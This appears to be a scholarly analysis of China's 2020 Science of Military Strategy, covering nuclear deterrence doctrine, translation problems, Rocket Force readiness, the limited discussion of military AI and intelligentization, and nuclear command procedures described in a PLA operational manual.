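The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* identifies five types of deterrence as important for China: nuclear, conventional, space, information and people's war. People's war means mobilizing the whole population to resist an invader alongside the army.

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* acknowledges that nuclear deterrence has limits. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a state can hardly use them in a real war, and threatening an opponent that also has them invites retaliation. Both problems make nuclear threats less believable and less able to prevent war. The book considers conventional deterrence more credible because advanced conventional weapons are accurate, controllable and, in its view, increasingly close to nuclear weapons in their effects.

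Space deterrence relies on the ability to jam, damage or destroy an opponent's space systems, whose functions include missile warning. Information deterrence relies mainly on the threat of cyber and electronic attack. The 2020 Science of Military Strategy notes that a victim may struggle to identify the source of such an attack, and that its effects can easily spread beyond the intended target. It lists these as characteristics of information deterrence and does not discuss what might follow if a nuclear power blamed the wrong country.

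The chapter names artificial intelligence only once, in the passage on people's war, which states that information technology and AI have given this old form of deterrence new vitality. The chapter also refers twice to "informatized and intelligentized" conditions, once about the importance of space in war and once about the media a state can use to send messages. None of these references is in the passage on nuclear deterrence. Searching the English translation for "intelligence" also turns up a description of people's war as a type of deterrence related to "national and military intelligence", but the Chinese (国情军情) means national and military conditions.

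Nuclear deterrence comes in three levels (pp. 128–129), according to the kind of force a state has and what it threatens to do.

| Level | Nuclear force | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Superior in numbers and quality | Disarming the opponent with a large first strike |
| Medium | "Sufficient and effective" | Damage that is limited in degree but still unbearable |
| Minimum | A small number of weapons | Attacks on cities |

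The English translation is imprecise about all three levels. It loses the idea of disarming the opponent, leaves out the name of the minimum level, and describes the medium level as having an "effective enough" number of weapons. The Chinese refers to a nuclear strike force that is sufficient and effective (足够、有效), which concerns quality as well as quantity.

The 2020 edition does not assign China to a level, but its vocabulary suggests the medium one. Later in the chapter, it says that China is building a "reasonable and sufficient" strategic force, using the same Chinese word for "sufficient", and that China's nuclear force must be capable of effective retaliation. It also calls China's deterrent limited and its weapons few, which would fit minimum deterrence equally well.

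The difference affects how large the force might become. A state that relies on minimum deterrence can stop building once it is confident that a few warheads would reach the enemy's cities. "Sufficient and effective" has no such obvious stopping point, because the number of missiles needed depends on how many would survive an attack and then get past the enemy's defences. Better American interceptors could therefore justify a larger Chinese force without any change in the principle.

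### Self-defence, limits, flexibility and effectiveness

The PLA National Defense University authors sum up Chinese thinking on deterrence in four words (pp. 133–134): self-defence, limited, flexible and effective (自卫、有限、灵活、有效).

The 2020 edition explains self-defence by contrasting China with the United States. It says that Washington deters to dominate, treats deterrence as a strategy in its own right, and favours pre-emptive attack, while China deters to prevent aggression, treats deterrence as a tool of a wider policy of "active defence", and acts only in response. This is a partisan account of American policy, but it shows how the University wants officers to see China's policy.

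The Chinese phrase 后发制人 means gaining the upper hand by striking after the enemy has struck. The phrase for pre-emption, 先发制人, differs by one character. The English translation renders 后发制人 correctly in the comparison with the United States, but in the discussion of flexibility it translates the same phrase as "pre-emptive measures" and calls these a basic principle of Chinese deterrence. A reader who relied on that sentence would think the 2020 edition recommends pre-emption, which it has just condemned.

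"Limited" means that China should not enter an arms race with stronger powers. The 2020 edition cites the Soviet Union as a warning, since it built weapons without regard to what it could afford.

Flexibility loosens the principle of acting second. The 2020 edition says China may use military means at any time, and can carry out "active and effective" strategic deterrence, when another state violates its territory, challenges national unity or threatens its development interests. "National unity" plainly includes Taiwan. A few lines later, the edition calls nuclear deterrence and people's war the basic means of Chinese deterrence and recommends combining them.

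The University probably does not approve of nuclear threats over Taiwan, although these statements together could suggest that it does, and the chapter doesn't rule them out as firmly as the 2013 edition did. In its discussion of effectiveness, the chapter says nuclear forces must be able to retaliate effectively, while conventional strategic forces must protect sovereignty, security and development interests. A dispute over Taiwan concerns sovereignty, so it is a task for conventional forces. This division of tasks is the closest the chapter comes to the Academy's limits.

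The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* says China should stress the effectiveness of its nuclear force even more than its limited size. It warns that stressing only the limited size would be one-sided, because a small force has to be a good one. It quotes Mao's advice on nuclear weapons, to have some, to have few, and to make them good. The English translation gives the first two parts as "a little more, a little less", which makes Mao seem to ask for both growth and cuts.

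That ordering can support either restraint or expansion. One planner could use it to argue for better missiles, safer shelters and faster communications in a force that stays the same size. Another could argue that a small force is no longer effective against a modern opponent and has to grow. The chapter gives no number that would settle the argument, and no method of calculating one.

### Signals that involve nuclear forces

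The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* describes eight methods of deterrence, from leaders' statements to small warning strikes. Several involve nuclear forces or could affect an opponent's nuclear forces.

The 2020 Science of Military Strategy lists changing military deployments in a crisis as one method of deterrence. Its examples include moving strategic nuclear weapons based on land, at sea or in the air (pp. 136–137), as well as massing troops and sending supplies forward. It advises mixing real preparations with feigned ones. Moving missiles sends a signal, but it also protects them, since a launcher that has left its base is harder to destroy. An opponent watching by satellite would see much the same thing whether China was sending a warning, hiding its missiles or getting ready to fire.

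China can also announce that it is raising its combat readiness. The 2020 edition recommends backing up the announcement with troop movements, more reconnaissance and, if necessary, local mobilization, to show that China would fight if an opponent forced it to. The passage is about the armed forces in general. For nuclear missiles, the method works best if they are normally kept at lower readiness, because a force already on high alert has less room to raise its readiness as a signal.

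The 2020 edition also lists displays of advanced weapons, including nuclear weapons, as a method of deterrence. It suggests parades, exhibitions, weapons tests, live firings and actual explosions. The list covers several kinds of weapon, including precision-guided missiles and space weapons, so it doesn't amount to a proposal for a nuclear test. China can make a display in public or leave it half hidden so that the opponent has to guess.

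The riskiest method may be what the 2020 Science of Military Strategy calls information attack. The book proposes attacking an opponent's command, early-warning, air-defence and missile-defence systems, for example by jamming communications satellites, using electronic-warfare aircraft against early-warning radars, and disrupting warning aircraft and data links. It classes these attacks as deterrence, so China might carry them out before a war, in the hope of preventing one.

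Most of these targets matter in a conventional fight over a nearby sea or island. But the United States uses some of its communications and warning systems for both conventional and nuclear operations. If some of these failed during a crisis, American officers would have to judge whether China was trying to frighten them or to blind them before a nuclear strike. The chapter does not mention this danger, although Kulacki found PLA strategists worried about the same threat to their own command systems.

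A warning strike is a small attack on an isolated military or political target, meant to show that China is willing to go further. The 2020 edition calls for avoiding harm to civilians and strictly controlling the scale, so it evidently refers to conventional weapons. But it also suggests using "strategic and campaign missiles", which are Rocket Force weapons that an opponent could mistake for nuclear ones.

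### Timing, red lines and the step to war

The last part of the chapter (pp. 138–141) gives advice on using these methods. It says the best time to deter an opponent is while its leaders are still weighing their options. A show of strength at that point can stop them from forming the will to act, or make them hesitate once they have.

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* says the message should tell the opponent how much China will tolerate, where its red line is, and what will happen if the opponent crosses it. China should also offer something in return if the opponent changes course. The book recommends speaking to the opponent's decision-makers directly or through a third country, and also using broadcasting and the internet. Throughout, China should keep checking the effect of its actions and leave itself room to manoeuvre.

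This is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with some of the methods. Satellite jamming could cut the channels through which the opponent would receive a message, and feigned preparations make it harder to persuade anyone that the next move is only a signal. The 2020 edition does not explain which consideration should take priority.

The 2020 Science of Military Strategy calls for the PLA to strike its direct opponent in wartime while deterring a "strong enemy" from intervening. It names no countries, but the obvious case is a war over Taiwan in which China tries to keep the United States out. The passage doesn't state what part nuclear forces would play. Their existence would make an American president more cautious even if China said nothing about them.

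The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* says that if deterrence fails, China should shift to actual combat in good time. It calls this shift a qualitative change, which commanders must plan carefully and never make blindly or in haste. It also says that forces engaged in deterrence should be ready to fight at any moment.

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* makes no exception for nuclear weapons in its advice on going over to combat when deterrence fails, although the step means something different for them. If a conventional threat fails and the opponent lands troops or blockades a port, China can attack with conventional forces. Under no first use, China can use nuclear weapons only after nuclear deterrence has failed, meaning that an enemy has already used them. Quoting the advice as a rule for nuclear escalation would leave out that condition.

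### The Rocket Force on alert

Chapter 20 is more specific about forces. It describes units with both nuclear and conventional capability, and calls for permanent high alert and a quick launch once ordered (p. 383). The next page describes the nuclear task as counterattacking after China is attacked.

Putting nuclear and conventional missiles in the same units makes those units more useful to the PLA and harder for an opponent to interpret. An enemy that attacks such a unit to stop its conventional missiles may also destroy nuclear ones. The Academy had feared that American conventional weapons would wear down China's nuclear force, and mixing the two kinds of missile makes that more likely, even if the enemy doesn't intend it.

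The alert requirement on page 383 seems at first to be inconsistent with the counterattack on page 384, because if China will fire only after an attack, it has no obvious reason to keep its missiles always ready to launch.

A force that waits to be attacked before launching still has good reasons to be ready. A surprise attack can come at any time, and crews on alert can move or shelter their launchers sooner. Speed also helps after the first warheads have exploded, because a second wave may follow and communications may keep getting worse. Quick launch also matters for conventional missiles, since a ship or an aircraft can move before a slow crew has fired. On this reading, the two pages are consistent, and China would still be hit first.

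Permanent high alert would also suit a force that launches on warning, because its crews wouldn't have hours to prepare their missiles. The words "after being attacked" don't rule out launch on warning if an attack begins when the enemy fires. Kulacki reported that writers at the Academy took that view of when an attack begins, but those at the University may not have shared it.

The sentence about quick launch does not settle which reading is right, because it covers only the time between the order and the launch. Leaders could give that order when a satellite detects incoming missiles or an hour after a city has been destroyed. Chapter 8, where one might expect to find the question discussed, has no passage like the Academy's 2013 one on launching before impact.

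"High alert" can mean that crews are on duty and ready to leave their bases, or that warheads are already on the missiles and the crews can fire within minutes. By Kulacki's account, China still stored its warheads and missiles separately in 2017. Page 383 could therefore describe a practice that had changed by 2020, a standard that the Rocket Force had not yet met, or a lower level of readiness.

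Chapter 11 covers an earlier stage, in which sensors detect a threat and the information travels to commanders. It calls for near-real-time processing and fewer transmission steps (pp. 217–219). Each relay station or headquarters that handles a warning adds delay before it reaches the top commanders.

Fewer steps can also mean fewer people checking the warning. An officer at an intermediate headquarters who compares a satellite alert with radar data adds delay, but may notice that the alert is false. Losing that check matters little if China means to wait for an explosion, because leaders will learn whether the warning was true before they retaliate. If they mean to launch before impact, the check may be the last chance to catch a mistake.

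The passage on early warning in chapter 11 does not mention AI. It calls for near-real-time processing without naming a technique. An engineer today might well use machine learning to pick out a missile's heat from background noise, but ordinary software can do much of this work. Chapter 20 does refer to intelligent technology, in a sentence on page 388, but that sentence is separate from chapter 11's requirements for the warning system.

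In a nuclear response, the changes described in chapters 11 and 20 would get warnings to leaders sooner and launch missiles sooner after the leaders' order. Neither change speeds up the decision itself. If delivering a warning and firing each take five minutes less, leaders have ten more minutes to think, provided the PLA doesn't use the time saved to set an earlier deadline. Faster networks can therefore give people more control over a launch, although many readers would see the same passages as a step towards removing people from the process.

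### Whether the approach to nuclear development changed

Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee compared the University's editions in a 2022 study note for the China Aerospace Studies Institute. They concluded that the 2020 book confirms a change in China's approach to developing its nuclear forces.

The 2020 edition's demand for permanent high alert is the best textual evidence that China may plan to respond faster to a nuclear attack. Such alert is very different from keeping warheads in separate storage. The edition's new section on early warning also supports this reading. A state that expected only to ride out an attack and reply days later would have less use for either, though early warning also serves conventional air and missile defence.

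Other evidence suggests continuity. Wuthnow's China Brief article begins by listing the main additions since 2017, and nuclear policy is not among them. Either the 2017 book already contained similar language on nuclear forces, or Wuthnow thought the differences too small to list. If the language was already there, any change came before the 2020 edition.

The goal of a "lean and effective" nuclear force (pp. 386–387) is not new either. China's 2006 defence white paper used the same phrase, when the arsenal was much smaller. Officials can keep the phrase however much the force changes, because "lean" does not specify a size and what counts as "effective" depends on the opponent. Its reuse is therefore weak evidence that China's plans had stayed the same, and equally weak evidence of a build-up.

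Timing may also have affected how Clay and Lee read the book. They were writing after researchers had found new missile silos in satellite images in 2021, which may have led them to read any passage compatible with a larger force as announcing one. The book predates those discoveries. An officer who read it in August 2020 would have learned that the force should be good enough to retaliate and ready to fire quickly, but would have had little reason to expect it to grow rapidly.

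Clay and Lee's conclusion is therefore more convincing on readiness than on the size of the arsenal. The University was teaching officers to expect a nuclear force on permanent alert, supported by faster warning, which is a real change from the older practice of assembling weapons after an attack. The 2020 edition's insistence that effectiveness matters more than limits leaves room for a much larger arsenal, but it does not show that its authors knew one was coming.

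## The 2020 edition on intelligentization and command

The 2020 Science of Military Strategy discusses military AI at length only in the sixth section of chapter 9 (pp. 174–180), which takes up about seven of the book's 452 pages. The chapter covers "military struggle in new domains", where "struggle" includes peacetime competition as well as fighting, as it does in the chapter on deterrence. The section is mostly about unmanned vehicles and how China should develop them, and it never mentions nuclear weapons.

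### Drones, robots and development policy

The section first explains why military AI matters, using drones, ground robots and unmanned ships as examples. Unmanned vehicles vary widely in how much AI they use. A drone flown by radio from the ground needs almost none, one that must navigate after losing its radio link needs more, and one that selects its own targets needs more still. A sentence about unmanned ships may therefore be about moving the crew off the ship and have little to do with AI.

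These vehicles scout, carry loads and attack. Their work is quite different from that of software used to help a senior commander choose a plan or to warn the Central Military Commission of incoming missiles. The section explains much more about what AI might do for a ship or a battalion than about what it might do in a headquarters.

The 2020 edition's discussion of intelligentization could have covered nuclear weapons without straying far from its subject. Unmanned ships might one day find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and drones might find mobile launchers on land. In March 2018, Vladimir Putin had also unveiled an underwater drone, now known as Poseidon, that Russia was building to carry a nuclear warhead.

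The section also covers competition among the great powers. Rivalry gives a country a reason to invest early in military AI, which the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* describes as still in its infancy. The section ends with five lines of guidance, ranging from top-level planning to civil-military integration. Top-level planning means that the centre sets priorities so that the services don't build incompatible systems. Civil-military integration means drawing on the work of companies and universities.

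This is advice for people who run budgets and research programmes. A rule for commanders would have to cover matters such as which decisions they may leave to software, who checks its output, and what to do when it fails. The emphasis on civilian industry also suits drones better than nuclear command. Companies already make the motors, cameras and navigation software drones need, but a state has good reason to keep outside suppliers away from the network that carries its launch orders.

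### Informatized wars with intelligentized features

Chapter 10, on war planning, describes the kind of war that officers should expect as "informatized local war" (pp. 182–185). A local war has limited aims and is fought in a limited area. The chapter discusses AI on page 185, where it states that military intelligentization is developing rapidly and that the intelligentized features of these wars are becoming steadily more apparent. That sentence still describes the wars as informatized, with intelligentization supplying some of their features.

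The PLA takes such differences in wording seriously. In 2004 China's leaders told it to prepare for "local wars under informatized conditions". In 2014 they dropped "conditions" and wrote of "informatized local wars". The change marked a judgement that networks and data had become the main feature of war, having earlier been part of the conditions in which it was fought. By that standard, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is cautious about AI, since it does not refer to "intelligentized local wars".

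Four years later, analysts in Taiwan still treated the next change of wording as only a possibility. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, Chai and Hsieh (2024) wrote that the PLA might revise its strategic guidelines from winning informatized wars to winning "intelligentized (conditions) wars" as China made progress in AI. Their brackets leave open whether the new wording would present AI as a condition of war or as its character. The current guidelines are secret, so outsiders could have missed a change, but Chai and Hsieh work at Taiwan's defence research institute and had little reason to play down a Chinese advance.

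### What a set phrase can tell a reader

The 2020 Science of Military Strategy refers in several places to "informatized and intelligentized conditions". In the Chinese text published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the phrase is 信息化智能化条件下, with no "and" between the two terms. The whole expression works as an adverb of circumstance, like "in modern conditions" at the start of an English sentence.

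For example, in its passage on space deterrence (p. 130), the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* lists what military satellites do, including reconnaissance, missile warning, weapons guidance, weather reports, navigation and communications. It then states that space forces matter more and more in wars under these conditions. Satellites did all these jobs for decades before anyone wrote of intelligentization, so removing the word "intelligentized" would not change the passage's argument.

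A useful test for any sentence containing "intelligentized" is to strike out the word and see whether the claim changes. The test helps prevent a misreading of page 130, where missile warning and intelligentization appear within a few lines of each other. Someone looking for AI in nuclear warning could easily quote them together, but "intelligentized" describes the wars there, and the 2020 edition makes no claim about how the warning satellites work.

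The authors have a separate term for AI technology (人工智能技术), which they use in the line on people's war without explaining what the AI would do. The set phrase is vaguer still, since intelligentization covers much more than AI. (Anyone searching the CSIS translation for the phrase should know that it spells the word "intelligenzation" on this occasion.)

Intelligentization has a larger role in chapter 10's new section on wartime political work, the PLA's term for the Communist Party's efforts to keep troops loyal and organized. According to Wuthnow's China Brief article, the 2020 edition says that hostile psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections have become "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars. In response, it proposes stronger party organization, tighter control of military news and more active use of social media such as WeChat (pp. 212–216).

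A set phrase is good evidence of an institution's vocabulary at a given date. By August 2020 the University had accepted that officers should think of AI and related technologies as part of the setting of war. The phrase isn't evidence that the PLA had a particular system, or wanted one for a particular task. Comparing the sentence with its counterpart in the 2017 revision would reveal a little more. If the older sentence had only "informatized conditions", an editor probably added the second term to update the book.

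### Command and decision-making

The 2020 edition mentions intelligentization, automation and faster command in scattered passages. The main passages outside chapter 9 are short, and few contain specific recommendations.

| Passage | Subject | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 8, p. 130 | Space forces in future war | Nothing; the set phrase gives the setting |
| Chapter 8, on people's war | AI as a source of new vitality | Nothing definite |
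| Chapter 10, pp. 182–185 | The character of future war | Nothing; a description |
| Chapter 10, pp. 212–216 | Wartime political work | Stronger party control of people and information |
| Chapter 11, pp. 217–219 | Reconnaissance and early warning | Near-real-time processing and fewer transmission steps |
| Chapter 13, pp. 264–267 | Joint operations | Close coordination across many domains |
| Chapter 18, p. 367 | Naval equipment | Research on intelligentized equipment |
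| Chapter 20, p. 388 | The Rocket Force | A better missile-warning system, and intelligent technology for asymmetric counters |
| Chapter 23 | Logistics | Unmanned and intelligentized support |
| Postscript, p. 452 | Why the University revised the book | Nothing; a reason |

None of these passages describes a machine making a decision. The early-warning pages in chapter 11 come closest to describing the work of a headquarters. They present reconnaissance and warning as collecting, processing and distributing intelligence so that leaders can make strategic decisions. If AI did some of the processing, it would be decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options while a person decides. But the passage doesn't mention AI, so even that role is the reader's inference.

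Chapter 13 contains a more important change for commanders. The PLA's strategic guidelines include a judgement about the "basic operational form", the dominant way of fighting, and Wuthnow found that the 2020 text changes it from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new form involves much closer coordination among land, sea, air, space, network and electromagnetic forces, and those that try to influence what people think. Commanders would have far more information to combine and less time to do it, which military writers in many countries cite as a reason to use AI in command. However, the change in chapter 13 concerns how closely forces coordinate, and it doesn't specify how much of that coordination computers should do.

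The 2020 edition treats logistics more directly. Chapter 23 covers both "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities" and improving command and control over the movement of fuel, medical supplies and spare parts.

The University revised chapter 3, on strategic decision-making, but probably added nothing about AI. One might expect to find AI there if the University wanted to teach senior officers that machines would share in their choices. The addition that Wuthnow picked out (p. 61) is that the guidelines should take account of how a state distributes its forces and resources, for instance between the main theatre of war and other regions. Wuthnow, who was looking for new material on intelligentization and gave examples from other chapters, would probably have mentioned an addition about AI in strategic decisions.

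Some Chinese military writing of the same period was much bolder. Nine months after the textbook came out, an article on the forum page of PLA Daily (2021) called decisions based only on commanders' experience dull and slow. However, the newspaper has also insisted that people must stay in command.

The 2020 edition contains little on this subject, which fits the state of the technology. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reported that PLA researchers regarded AI-enabled command and control as the next development after unmanned systems, but still a distant one. They saw political risk, bias and unreliable systems as serious obstacles, along with shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people. Data is scarce partly because the PLA has not fought a war recently. Nouwens described a plan to make up for this with AI-enabled simulations, which would train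 officers and produce data for an eventual "command brain".

### The Rocket Force sentence on page 388

The 2020 edition discusses AI and the missile force together in one sentence, on page 388. There it calls for a better missile-warning system and the active use of intelligent technology to develop asymmetric counters. An asymmetric counter is a weapon or method that exploits an opponent's weakness rather than trying to match its strength. Cheap decoys that use up expensive interceptors would be an example.

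The usual English wording comes from the partly automated translation, so the phrase "intelligent technology" has to be read carefully. It almost certainly translates 智能技术, technology with machine intelligence, because a phrase about spying would more likely have been translated as "intelligence technology". The sentence is therefore probably about AI or something close to it. The translation is less reliable on how closely the two halves of the sentence are connected, which makes a good deal of difference to how the sentence can be read.

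The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* can be read as calling for AI in the warning system. The two ideas appear side by side, and machine learning could help provide the near-real-time processing sought in chapter 11.

The wording is evidence against this reading, though. The intelligent technology is meant for developing counters, and a warning system doesn't counter anything until someone acts on the warning. Warning satellites and radars aren't asymmetric either. The United States and Russia have had both for decades, and China is copying them by building its own. Even if the passage does refer to AI in warning, people could still check the alarm and decide what to do.

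The sentence makes better sense as a call for AI in the missiles, or in the equipment that helps them get through defences. China can't easily match American missile defence, and building missiles that evade it is a classic asymmetric answer. Onboard software might change a missile's course when a radar starts to track it. It might also let missiles share information, so that if the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its target.

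Much of this would be more useful for conventional missiles than for nuclear ones. A missile aimed at an aircraft carrier has to find a ship that has moved since launch and pick it out from the ships around it. A nuclear warhead aimed at a city has a fixed target and doesn't have to land very close to the centre. Since the Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile, the sentence could be entirely about conventional weapons.

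The Rocket Force sentence could also be little more than a general exhortation. Wuthnow found that most of the service chapters in the 2020 edition treat intelligentization as a requirement for developing forces. The navy chapter, which used to discuss mechanized and informatized systems, now calls for progress on a range of "intelligentized equipment" (p. 367). If most services have such a sentence, the Rocket Force would probably have one even if its specialists had no project in mind.

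The exhortation probably explains why the sentence is in the chapter, and the search for ways past missile defences explains its wording. Both fit a chapter on building up a force. The sentence doesn't support the idea that AI would choose when to launch, because it doesn't mention commanders, orders or decisions. To reach that idea, a reader has to add two steps that aren't in the text, first attaching "intelligent technology" from one half of the sentence to the warning system in the other half, and then assuming that an automated warning would lead to an automated launch.

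### Whether the book announced a new kind of war

In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, an article in the Journal of East Asia Security, Mayer (2025) makes the boldest claim for the book's importance. Mayer argues that the 2020 edition marks a decisive turn in PLA doctrine because it raises intelligentized warfare to "the dominant paradigm of future conflict". According to Mayer, the book makes AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations (efforts to influence what people perceive and believe) essential to China's strategy.

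A reader who read the postscript and then searched the book for "intelligentization" could reasonably conclude that the University had adopted a new theory of war. The postscript calls the shift to intelligentized warfare a major trend, and the word also appears in chapters on subjects as different as ships and supplies.

But chapter 10 of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* makes clear how far war has moved along this trend, and it tells officers to plan for informatized war. Mayer cites the book without page numbers and doesn't discuss page 185 or the statement that military AI is in its infancy. That statement doesn't refute the claim by itself, because a technology in its infancy could still dominate war in the long run. But it makes it unlikely that the book was meant to describe an established paradigm.

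The comparison with 2017 also counts against a decisive turn towards intelligentization in 2020. Wuthnow describes the 2020 text as expanding on references to intelligentization that were already in the 2017 revision. His article lists the section in chapter 10 as new, but not the long section on AI in chapter 9, which may therefore go back to 2017, at least in part. The 2020 edition also changes the basic operational form, which is the PLA's judgement about the dominant way of fighting. It describes the new form as "multi-domain", even though the term "intelligentized" was available.

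Wuthnow thinks the additions matter because PLA analysts had studied these technologies for many years, but the subject was only beginning to reach the most authoritative teaching materials. The 2020 edition is evidence that senior officers had started to learn about intelligentization as part of their regular syllabus. This is a smaller development than a change of doctrine, but it is better documented.

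Mayer also claims that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them. If the textbook contained this statement, it would be its most important one about AI and command. But Mayer cites an article by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, not the textbook, and the claim doesn't appear on page 185 or in the passages on joint operations and early warning. It is plausible as a guess about how the Communist Party would want to use AI, because the party guards its control of the armed forces closely and senior leaders might welcome a tool that let them follow operations in detail.

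Some of the article's other arguments rely on later evidence. Mayer cites a Chinese paper from 2024 to show that the PLA treats artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) as an extension of intelligentization. The article also links the textbook to the language models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded after the book came out. These may be fair points about China today, but they can't show what the University meant in August 2020, when officers reading about military AI would have thought first of drones and image recognition.

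Mayer also does not claim that the book gives AI a role in nuclear command. The article says that Chinese doctrine is changing deterrence and the risk of escalation in East Asia, but quoting that beside the Rocket Force sentence could wrongly suggest that the two form a single argument.

### What the silence proves

The University's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* covers both nuclear weapons and AI, but these passages do not connect the two, except perhaps on page 388. This omission is evidence against a PLA plan to use AI in nuclear command only if the book would probably have mentioned such a plan had one existed.

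Probability theory makes the point exactly. Call the plan *H* and the book's silence *S*. Then the chance that the plan exists, given the silence, is

P(*H*|*S*) = P(*S*|*H*) P(*H*) / [P(*S*|*H*) P(*H*) + P(*S*|not *H*) P(not *H*)]

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the PLA had a secret plan of this kind. Suppose also that a book on open sale would omit such a plan 90 percent of the time if it existed, and would not mention one 99 percent of the time if it did not. The lack of any mention should then lower the reader's estimate only slightly, from 20 percent to about 18.5 percent.

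Another hypothesis is that the University wanted to teach its officers that AI would have a part in nuclear command. It would do that in a textbook, so if the hypothesis were true, the chance of silence would be low, perhaps one in twenty. Starting again from 20 percent, the estimate falls to just over 1 percent. The figures are invented, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact values. The silence is therefore strong evidence about what the University was teaching in its published course, but weak evidence about what the PLA was planning in secret.

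There are also ordinary explanations for the gap. Different specialists wrote the chapters, and people who know about drones may know little about nuclear command. The Rocket Force chapter may assume that the party's top leaders decide on nuclear use, and so leave out that a computer doesn't. There may also have been no AI system for nuclear command to discuss in 2020.

It is harder to argue that AI in war was a forbidden subject. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), at the US research organization CNA, surveyed 52 Chinese articles on "intelligent warfare" that party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. The University was revising its textbook for most of that time. The textbook could have discussed AI on the battlefield more boldly, since others were doing so in official media. But AI in nuclear command is a much more sensitive matter, and the University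 may not have been as free to write about it.

The section on military AI does not propose letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it also contains no rule that a human must approve a launch. China may have had such a rule in 2020, though evidence for it has to come from other texts.

AI has changed a lot since 2020, so a new edition would probably have to cover its use in headquarters in more detail. If the University discussed AI in every other kind of command and still left out the nuclear forces, the omission would be more informative than the one in 2020 because it would look deliberate. PLA contacts have suggested to Wuthnow that the University may now handle strategy while the Academy concentrates on lower levels of war. A new edition, if there is one, may well come from the University, which would allow a direct comparison with the 2020 text.

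## Operational manuals and the command of a nuclear counterattack

The strategy textbooks explain why and when China would retaliate, while operational manuals cover how the order would reach a missile crew. Foreign scholars often cite one such manual, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (第二炮兵战役学). A committee of military educators wrote it for the people who operate the missiles, and the PLA distributed it to authorized readers in 2004. In PLA usage, a campaign is the level of war between strategy and a single battle. Kulacki (2014) prefers "operations" in the title because "campaigns" makes the 405-page training manual sound like another book on strategy.

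The manual is classified, and foreign scholars first worked from leaked copies. A full English translation, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, has since appeared online. Kulacki translated the whole section on nuclear threats during a conventional war (pp. 294–296) and a sentence from page 298. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham cites and paraphrases the pages on command in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019). Arguments about the manual's exact wording can therefore rely on Kulacki's translation but not on Cunningham's paraphrases, which support only claims about substance.

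According to Kulacki, the manual repeatedly reminds missile crews that no first use is fundamental to Chinese nuclear planning. This is better evidence that the PLA plans around the promise than another white paper or diplomatic statement would be, because a government has little reason to reassure foreigners in a book it doesn't want them to read.

### From the leadership to the launch crew

According to page 298, the missile force attacks the enemy's important strategic targets on the orders of the "Supreme Command", and only after the enemy has attacked China with nuclear weapons. The passages that Kulacki translated don't define the Supreme Command. Cunningham, citing a Chinese book from 2015, writes that the top military leaders on the Central Military Commission and the top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must authorize nuclear use. They must also authorize any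 increase in the nuclear force's alert level.

The commission set out the basic chain of command in regulations in 1967. Orders went from the commission to the Second Artillery's headquarters, then to a missile base, then to a battalion. By 2004 the chain also included the launch company, below the battalion (p. 161). Cunningham thinks that since the reforms of 2015–16 an order probably passes first through the commission's joint operations command centre. The army, navy and air force take their orders through regional commands, but the nuclear missile units take theirs from Beijing without going through a regional commander.

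The first order in a crisis would probably be to raise the alert level, well before any order to fire. Cunningham wrote in 2019 that in peacetime China kept its warheads in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, and that only the top leadership could release them to the missile units. Support units attached to the missile forces probably take charge of the warheads when they arrive (p. 162). At the second of three alert levels, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so. Reserve and rear command posts are staffed only at these two higher levels. The government has described part of this openly. *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* (Kristensen, 2009) noted that a white paper had for the first time set out how the force would go on alert in stages.

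Specialists distinguish negative control, which prevents any launch without an order, from positive control, which ensures a launch when the order comes. Storing warheads under a mountain strengthens negative control but weakens positive control, since a surprise attack could come while the warheads and missiles are apart. Cunningham points out that China probably has technical locks on its weapons, which should have made separate storage unnecessary, but that it kept the practice anyway. Chinese leaders have chosen strict control over a force more likely to survive when the two conflicted.

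Missile crews would expect to wait out an attack, and they train to live and work in underground shelters for long periods on rationed food and water. A 2001 study guide on campaign theory, which Cunningham also cites, calls for the force to go on alert when warned of an imminent attack so that more of it survives (p. 389). The PLA began building a system to detect nuclear explosions in 1974, and its official glossary lists ways to detect them, including by seismic waves, electromagnetic pulses and radiation. Leaders can learn from such sensors that a warhead has exploded, which they need to know to retaliate after an attack, but this information comes too late for launch on warning.

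The procedures that Cunningham takes from the manual suit a force that waits for an attack to land before it launches. She cites two later strategy textbooks, the Academy's 2013 edition and the University's 2015 edition, for the idea that China could launch on warning (p. 363). Both institutions' textbooks therefore included the idea, although the University's 2020 chapter on deterrence doesn't mention it.

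The manual provides for radio, cable, fibre-optic and satellite links, so that if an attack disables one, another can carry the order. If the enemy has destroyed a missile base, headquarters can directly command the units under that base (p. 336). If a unit has lost every link, liaison officers may deliver the order in person (p. 349).

Both fallbacks deliver a decision from above. Neither lets a unit that has lost contact decide for itself or hands the decision to a machine. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have authorized anyone lower down to launch if an attack kills them. Without such authorization, nobody would be left with the authority to send a launch order, by courier or otherwise. The leadership may have addressed this in documents more secret than a training manual, or may have accepted the risk in order to keep control.

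The manual covers land-based missiles. Its last resort, delivering orders by hand, would not work for a submerged submarine, as the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has pointed out. Cunningham suggests that this may lead leaders to consider giving submarine crews some authority in advance, which would break with the rule.

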